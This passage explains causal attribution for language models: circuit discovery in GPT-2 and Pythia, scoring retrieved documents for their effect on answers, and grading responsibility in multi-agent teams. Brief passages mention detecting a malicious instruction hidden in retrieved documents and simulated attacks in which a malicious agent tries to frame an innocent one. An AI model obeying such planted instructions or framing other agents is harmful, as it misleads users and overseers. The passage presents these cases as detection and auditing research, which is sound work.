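Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that the smallest circuit that fully reproduces the output needs every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage needs every input to the OR and ADDER gates but only one input to each AND gate.

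Their combined method searches in both directions and labels a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. The analysis assumes that the gate connects directly to the output, so it does not cover gates that feed into other gates, as in A ∨ (B ∧ C). Suppose we apply the labels to the three heads anyway, and noising returns {B, C} while denoising returns {A, C}. Then B gets the label AND, A gets OR and C gets ADDER, even though B and C have the same role. If noising returns {A} instead, the combined result omits B.

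Chen and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small with three tasks, including the one about Mary and John. They searched for circuits with ACDC, which is greedy; EAP, which uses gradients; and EdgePruning, which trains a mask over the connections. For circuits of the same size, removing one found by the combined method damaged performance more than removing one found by noising alone. The difference was largest for EAP, as the theory predicts.

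The combined circuits also varied less when the researchers repeated the search with different random seeds. The table shows how many more connections differed, on average, between two noising circuits than between two combined circuits, for the task about Mary and John:

| Search method | Circuits of 1,000 connections | Circuits of 5,000 connections |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 21.8 | 127 |
| EAP | 4.7 | 14.5 |
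| EdgePruning | 89.6 | 509.5 |

The combined circuits reproduced the model's output only about as well as the noising circuits did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their contribution mainly theoretical.

The inputs to the gates support the idea that OR gates represent backups. Most OR gates received connections from components with the same function, such as several induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. AND gates usually combined different functions. For example, an induction head needed input from both a head that detects repeated words and one that tracks the previous word.

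The measured frequency of each gate depends on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while EAP and EdgePruning found far fewer OR connections. ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output. The labels also depend on the relative sizes of the two circuits, because many ADDER connections are labelled AND when the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one. The experiments therefore show that OR gates occur in GPT-2 small, but they don't establish how much of its computation is redundant.

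### Removing several components together

Database causality handles backups with a contingency set. Mueller suggests a version of this for preemption, in which the investigator ablates the components already found and checks whether others now matter. This does not work for heads A, B and C, because no single ablation has any effect, so there is no first component to start from. The investigator would have to try pairs. GPT-2 medium has 384 attention heads, which form 73,536 pairs and about 9.4 million triples, and each combination must be tested on a whole set of prompts.

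The joint effect of several components cannot be predicted by adding up their separate effects. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) show this in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* with a test of gender bias. One of their prompts is "The technician told the customer that she", which they alter by replacing "she" with "he". They compare the probabilities of a continuation that makes "she" the customer ("could pay with cash") and one that makes "she" the technician ("had completed the repair"). For some pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, patching both had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects, and for other pairs the effect was smaller than the sum.

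To find a good set without testing every combination, Yan and colleagues let each component's activity be a mixture of its normal value and its value on the altered prompt. They adjust all the mixtures at once by gradient descent to increase the total effect. A growing penalty pushes each mixture towards one value or the other, until the number of patched components is small enough. These are the results for GPT-2 medium, where the effect is the relative change in the ratio of the two continuations' probabilities:

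| Selection method | Effect, 10% of heads | Effect, 40% of heads | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest single effects | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.8 min |
| greedy, one head at a time | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357 min |
| gradient descent on mixtures | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.6 min |

The gradient method came close to the greedy search's results in less than a hundredth of the time. Its advantage over ranking components by their single effects was modest for heads here, but much larger for individual neurons. It returns one influential set, but doesn't guarantee that the set is the best one or that every member is needed.

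*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns a ranking of all the components. At each step, it chooses a random number *k*, keeps approximately the top *k* components, and replaces the activity of the rest with activity from another prompt. It then adjusts the ranking to preserve the original answer. Because the method tests components while many others are replaced, it can detect ones that have backups, as datamodels do for training data. It also works on weights. In one 8-billion-parameter model, restoring 1% of the weights to their values before fine-tuning removed a behaviour that fine-tuning had introduced.

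On a public benchmark for finding circuits, the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up scored 1.95. The score averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, so circuits that matched the full model exactly at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that many of the circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the full model did, so they are not accurate copies of it. Presumably they left out components that work against the right answer. Arora and colleagues recognise this problem and also measure whether small circuits still favour the right answer. On that measure, their method was either ahead of the best alternative or close behind it, depending on the type of component.

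A ranking also cannot represent alternatives. Listing A first, followed by B and C, does not show that B and C are sufficient without A.

### What to put in a component's place

When researchers ablate a component, they usually replace its activity with zero, its average, or its value on another prompt. Even using the average can create a combination of activity that no input produces. Mueller gives the example of two neurons whose joint activity always lies on a circle, but whose average is at the centre.

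Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this choice can change the conclusion. In their main task, a model reads five random words, a target word and ten other words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. They searched for circuits separately in four groups of words, from rare to common, and in a fifth group that mixed them. They then took the connections found for only one group and added them to the core that all five shared. The table shows how much this raised accuracy on the group the connections came from, in percentage points:

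| Model | Activity from another prompt | Average activity | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 30.4 | 40.1 | 12.7 |
| Pythia 410M | 45.0 | 36.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 75.6 | 14.1 | 0.4 |

When the replacement was activity from another prompt, the added connections helped their own group slightly but significantly more than the other groups. The advantage was not significant with average activity, and it nearly vanished with zeros. The test with zeros is weak evidence about the larger models, because their accuracy was close to zero with or without the added connections. On its own, the result with activity from another prompt could suggest that the model processes rare and common words differently.

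A component's responsibility depends on the replacement value as well as on the network. For example, an attention head has responsibility 1 if replacing its output with zeros ends the behaviour, but at most 1/2 under an intervention that replaces the output with its average and leaves the behaviour intact.

### Different circuits that pass the same tests

A circuit passes a sufficiency test if it reproduces the behaviour on its own, and a necessity test if removing it ends the behaviour. In the three-item example, {A, B} and {A, C} each pass both tests and no smaller set does, so even with three components the tests do not identify a unique circuit.

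Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the circuits in networks small enough to search completely. One network computed "exclusive or" with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits in it that could each compute the function perfectly on their own, and they could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. When they trained networks of different sizes on simple logic gates, the median number of explanations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. The numbers fell when one network had to learn several gates at once.

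These counts include circuits with unnecessary parts, but Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest circuit still leaves more than one explanation. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

In language models, too, different circuits can account for the same behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, three for each group of words in each model. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits for the same group. Yet the circuits worked equally well on one another's test data, and removing any of them reduced accuracy to below 0.5%. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement also found circuits that differed in structure but worked on one another's inputs.

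The procedure can detect real differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The circuits for copying and for answering from memory differed in structure and in what they could do.

A lenient test can make the circuits look better than they are. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of each component in a circuit, including those the search did not select. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the accuracy of the core shared by all five groups by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

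Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most of the circuits it finds. In the four larger models, the connections found for at least three of the five groups were enough to achieve nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. But a majority vote can discard components that substitute for each other. If half the searches return {A, B} and the other half {A, C}, only A has a majority, and removing A alone does not prevent the outcome. Listing the different circuits, as one lists minimal removal sets in a database, would show that either B or C must also be removed.

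## Experiments that remove prompt documents or agents' messages

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the prompt before answering. Retrieved documents are more like database rows than any other candidate cause of a model's output, because each is a separate item that an investigator can delete without putting anything in its place. A neuron's activity, by contrast, has to be replaced with some other value. There are often only five or ten retrieved documents, and testing each subset takes one run of the model, so an investigator can test all 32 subsets of five documents or all 1,024 subsets of ten.

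Suppose a search returns two news articles that both give a company's profit margin as 12%, and the model has no other way to find the figure:

| Articles in the prompt | Does the model answer 12%? |
|---|---|
| both | yes |
| only the first | yes |
| only the second | yes |
| neither | no |

Deleting either article alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. Once one article is gone, however, the answer depends on the other. Each therefore has a contingency set of one article and a responsibility of 1/2. More copies lower the scores, but not all at the same rate:

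| Articles with the figure | Leave-one-out | Responsibility | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/16 |

### Random deletions and single deletions

As with training documents, a source in the prompt can support a statement without having led the model to write it. The reverse also happens. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no source supports the statement, but the misread sentence still caused it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, look for causes of this kind:

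1. Split the documents into sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random half or so of the sources, and compute the probability that the model now gives to its original response.
3. Repeat this 32 to 256 times.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds of the response from the sources present. Each source's weight is its score.

The fit uses LASSO, which penalises large weights and so sets most of them to zero. This works because usually only a few sources affect any one statement. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

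Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of questions and news summaries. They deleted the highest-scoring sources and measured how far the probability of the response fell. Even with only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives. Scores based on the models' attention came close for Llama-3-8B but did badly for Phi-3-mini. In a security test, also reported in *ContextCite*, the method ranked a malicious instruction hidden in the documents first more than 95% of the time. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that uses deletions on many examples to learn how to convert attention into scores, so that analysing each new prompt takes little compute.

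A linear formula can identify both articles on the profit margin but, like a datamodel, it can't express that they are alternatives. Suppose the answer has a probability of 95% with either article or both, and 5% with neither. Without the LASSO penalty, the best fit gives the articles equal weights. It then predicts that deleting one would lower the probability from 99% to 81%, when it would actually stay at 95%. Random deletions can also miss backups, as they can with training data. If five sentences state the figure, there is a 36% chance that none of 32 runs deletes all five.

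Leave-one-out takes one run for each source, plus one with everything present. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, speed it up with three shortcuts:

- Reuse the computation for the text before the deleted source, which the deletion can't affect. This saves about half of the arithmetic.
- Delete whole paragraphs first, then test individual sentences only in the paragraphs with the largest effects.
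- Let a smaller model from the same family score the large model's response.

Together, the shortcuts can make leave-one-out over 300 times faster. For Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation with the exact scores was 0.94 for scores from an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 for scores from a 1-billion-parameter model. But a good approximation of leave-one-out also gives zero to each copy of a duplicated fact. If the copies are in different paragraphs, the paragraph step discards both. If they are in the same paragraph, deleting the paragraph has a large effect and deleting either sentence has none, which would at least alert an investigator to the second copy.

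### Searching for the smallest deletion

Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2024), in *RAGE Against the Machine*, present a tool that searches for the smallest set of documents whose deletion changes the model's answer. It tries single documents, then pairs, and so on. Within each size, it starts with the documents that have the highest relevance scores from the search engine or the model's attention. The tool can also start from an empty prompt and look for the smallest set of documents that produces a given answer.

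In the three-item example, no single deletion changes the answer, so RAGE moves on to pairs and stops at {A, B} or {A, C}. Starting from an empty prompt, it finds {A}. If the first successful deletion removes *k* documents, each of them has a responsibility of exactly 1/*k*, and no other document has more. This is true even if the outcome is not monotone, because no smaller deletion changes the answer. Because RAGE stops at one set, it can miss other documents with the same responsibility. In this example, it misses either B or C.

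RAGE also looks for the smallest change in the order of the documents that changes the answer. Rorseth and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B to name the best of three tennis players, using documents that ranked them by different statistics. The model chose Roger Federer, and every combination of documents that led to this answer included the one that ranked players by match wins. Moving that document from first to second place changed the answer to Novak Djokovic. In another case, the model correctly named Coco Gauff as the latest US Open champion, but named the previous year's winner when the document about Gauff was nearer the middle. Rorseth and colleagues present these as demonstrations and do not measure how often such changes occur.

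*Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) extends this approach to if-then rules that summarise a model's answers across many combinations, and uses shortcuts to end the search early.

### Credit for each source

Search engines that answer questions directly send fewer visitors to the sites they draw on, so there is interest in paying sites according to their contribution. The Shapley value is a popular choice because it divides a fixed total. *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) computed it exactly for questions with ten documents each, five of them relevant, and compared it with approximations based on 32, 64 or 100 subsets instead of all 1,024. The most accurate approximation was Kernel SHAP, which fits a weighted linear formula, much as ContextCite does. The Shapley value's axiom about addition concerns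 adding two outcomes, not two documents, so it holds for any numerical outcome. Nematov and colleagues write that their setting violates the axioms because the documents' effects aren't additive, but this misapplies that axiom.

*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) attributes an answer to its sources without deleting any of them. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. A set of sources gets the highest score among its members for each key point, which makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. If two articles support the profit margin with scores of 1 and 0.4, they share the first 0.4 equally and the better one gets the remaining 0.6, so their Shapley values are 0.8 and 0.2.

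On a set of 100 questions with six sources each, the top-ranked sources had an overlap of 0.88 with human judgments of relevance, where 1 is perfect. The method used 5.4% of the tokens that exact Shapley values required. But it measures which sources support the answer, not which ones the model used, and it can't represent sources that support the answer only in combination. In the profit margin prompt, neither table B nor table C alone contains any information about the margin, so the method would attribute the answer entirely to table A.

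If publishers are paid by Shapley value, a document earns less when others duplicate its information. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) counts this as an advantage because it encourages publishers to produce something unique. The same effect would also cut the income of a newspaper whose story others had copied.

Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami (2026), in *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs*, score a document by comparing how much the model's answers vary in meaning when it sees only that document with how much they vary when it sees all the documents. They replaced one of five documents with a false one and collected 3,000 wrong answers. The false document ranked first in 86% of cases, a small improvement over asking a model to identify it, which worked in about 82%. The variation with all the documents is the same whichever document is being scored,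 so the ranking depends only on how consistent the answers are with each document alone. A document that made the model consistently give some other answer would therefore also rank high.

### What still differs from a query

A model can sometimes answer from memory. If asked where Marie Curie was born, most models would probably say Warsaw without any documents. Deleting documents would then not change the answer, so every document would score zero by any of these measures. In database terms, the model's parameters are like an exogenous row that is sufficient for the answer. A score of zero doesn't prove that the model ignored the documents, because it may have read the answer there and used memory only after the deletion. Running the model once with no documents is enough to show that it can answer from memory, but not whether it did so when the documents were present.

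The tennis examples show that the order of documents can affect a model, whereas the order of rows in a table doesn't affect a query. Deleting the first document moves all the others up, so part of the deletion's effect may come from their new positions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention the option of putting a placeholder where the deleted text was, but chose not to use one. Patel and colleagues shuffle the sources before each run, after finding that one model gave better scores when the relevant sources came first.

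A further difference is that a language model may sample its tokens. RAGE compares answers, so a change may then be due to chance. ContextCite and AttriBoT avoid this by computing the probability of the original response, but that probability depends on the wording. After a deletion, the model might still give the right margin in a different sentence, and the score would fall. Another model can grade the new answers instead, but its grades can be inconsistent. In one example from Patel and colleagues, two answers with the same meaning received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0.

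When ContextCite explains one sentence of a response, it keeps the earlier sentences fixed. If the response states the profit and revenue before working out the margin, the model can calculate the margin from its own text. Deleting tables B and C would then seem to have little effect on the margin, although the profit and revenue figures came from those tables.

### Grading agents by responsibility

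In a team of agents, each agent is a program, often built on a language model, that acts in steps and exchanges messages with the others. These messages are separate items too, but removing one may change everything the other agents do afterwards. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, developed a system to assign responsibility when such a team causes harm, for example when robots in a factory injure someone. Every message carries its author's signature, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, and the effect it is meant to have. The analysis has three steps:

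1. Production test: drop every message whose intended effect didn't occur or didn't contribute to the harm through a recorded chain of events.
2. Grading: among the remaining messages, and any required messages that nobody sent, find the minimal causes under Halpern's 2015 definition. A cause's grade is 1 divided by the number of its messages plus the number of variables held fixed. An agent gets the highest grade of any cause that includes one of its messages.
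3. Replay: run the events again without the cause, and report it only if the risk of harm falls by a set amount.

Du and Chen prove that for monotone outcomes nothing has to be held fixed, and that the minimal causes are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal supports. The grades then equal database responsibility. If either of two commands could have caused a collision alone, each has a grade of 1/2. Du and Chen state that the grades are not shares and need not add up to 1. For example, if a collision required three commands, each would have a grade of 1.

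The production test supplies information that deletions alone can't. In one simulated accident, two commands both take effect, and either is enough to cause the harm. In another, the messages are identical, but a lockout stops the second command from taking effect. Any method that uses only the messages must give the second command the same score in both accidents. Audita gives it 1/2 in the first and 0 in the second, because it also records which commands took effect. For a single language model, the equivalent would be a record of whether the model read the margin in sentence A or calculated it by dividing the figures in B and C.

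The time an exact search takes roughly doubles with each added candidate message, from 0.92 seconds with 8 candidates to 15 seconds with 12 and 62 seconds with 14. At that rate, 20 candidates would take about an hour. An exact replay requires fixed model weights and random seeds, and the replays must run one at a time because running several together changes how the computer rounds numbers. When only a model's provider can run it, Audita has to repeat each replay and estimate the change in risk.

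Du and Chen also tested Audita on a team of language models solving school maths problems, in which they had planted errors. The system includes a list of duties. For example, the agent that combines the answers must follow a stated rule. The error in the table is the total difference between a method's scores and the correct ones.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| a language model names the culprit | 0.589 |
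| change one message at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Audita with duties, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

Without duties, Audita did no better than changing one message at a time, so its improvement on this test came from the duties, not the contingencies. The correct scores are based on Audita's definitions of duty and responsibility, which puts the Shapley value at a disadvantage. Even so, the Shapley value had a lower error than Audita with the smallest model tested (0.041 against 0.111).

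Separating duty from causation protects agents that others try to frame. Du and Chen simulated 600 incidents involving two kinds of attack. In one, a malicious agent causes harm only if an innocent agent has sent a certain message. In the other, the harm would have been inevitable, but the malicious agent arranges for the innocent agent alone to be able to prevent it. In all 600 incidents, the innocent agent became a genuine cause, with a responsibility of 1. Audita never found the innocent agent at fault, because that agent had broken no duty.

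### Looking for a single culprit

Most work on failures in agent teams looks for the one agent and one step at fault. A common test is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which human annotators marked the decisive error. Du and Chen cite a best published result of 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. These runs can't be replayed, and without replay Audita loses its advantage. A reduced version of Audita named the right agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language models that only read the logs.

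Definitions of the decisive step also differ. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines it as the earliest wrong action that contributed to the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. Suppose A, B and C are mistakes by three agents, and a task fails if A happens or if B and C both happen. If they happen in the order B, C, A and nobody can correct them, the decisive step is B under the first definition and C under the second. Neither definition selects A, although A alone would have caused the failure. Each mistake has responsibility 1/2 regardless of the order, and correcting only B or only C would not have saved the task.

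*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) acknowledges that labels for the decisive step are costly and often ambiguous. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that combines several perspectives on which steps led to the failure.

Another approach is to change parts of the messages and run the team again. *CAM* (Lyu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) did this with teams of agents that write software. It divided the agents' outputs into features, such as the algorithm or the programming language, because the usual test, disabling a whole agent, doesn't show which of the agent's decisions mattered. It then introduced realistic errors into the features, singly and in combination, and ranked the features with a score inspired by responsibility. Improving only the three highest-ranked features repaired 73.6% of failures. In 78.8% of cases,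 the choice of programming language affected whether the final program was correct only when another feature also changed, so a test that changes one feature at a time would usually have missed this effect.
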